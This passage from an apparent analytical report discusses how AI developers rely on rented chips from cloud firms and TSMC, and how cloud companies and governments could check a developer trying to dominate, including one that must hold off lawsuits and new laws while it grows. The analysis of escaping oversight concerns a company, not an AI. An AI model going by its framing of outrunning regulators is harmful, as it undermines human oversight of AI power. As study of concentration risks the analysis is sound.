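OpenAI and Anthropic also rent most of their chips. If cloud companies had charged OpenAI 50 cents more per H100e-hour, its fleet at the end of 2025 would have cost another $7.6 billion a year. Long contracts delay such increases, and cloud companies don't want to lose their largest customers. But if one developer seemed about to dominate the market, Google and Microsoft would have good reason to keep more chips for themselves. Dean expected the leading developer to build its own data centres and to own about 6% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2027, but it would still need TSMC's chips.

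Governments could act more directly, by using competition law against the company, blocking its chip imports or taking over its data centres. Davidson expects a government to have strong national-security reasons to intervene, because a company that can build factories that quickly can also build weapons. The company would have to hold off lawsuits and new laws for the months or years it needed to grow.

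The United States has so far been reluctant to restrict its developers. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a slower pace in September 2026, President Trump rejected new rules and dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax". A government that sees no need for safety rules might still object to a company more powerful than itself. It could also find a large developer easily, because the developer's data centres use as much electricity as a city, whereas a newcomer's first few thousand rented chips could pass for any other customer's.
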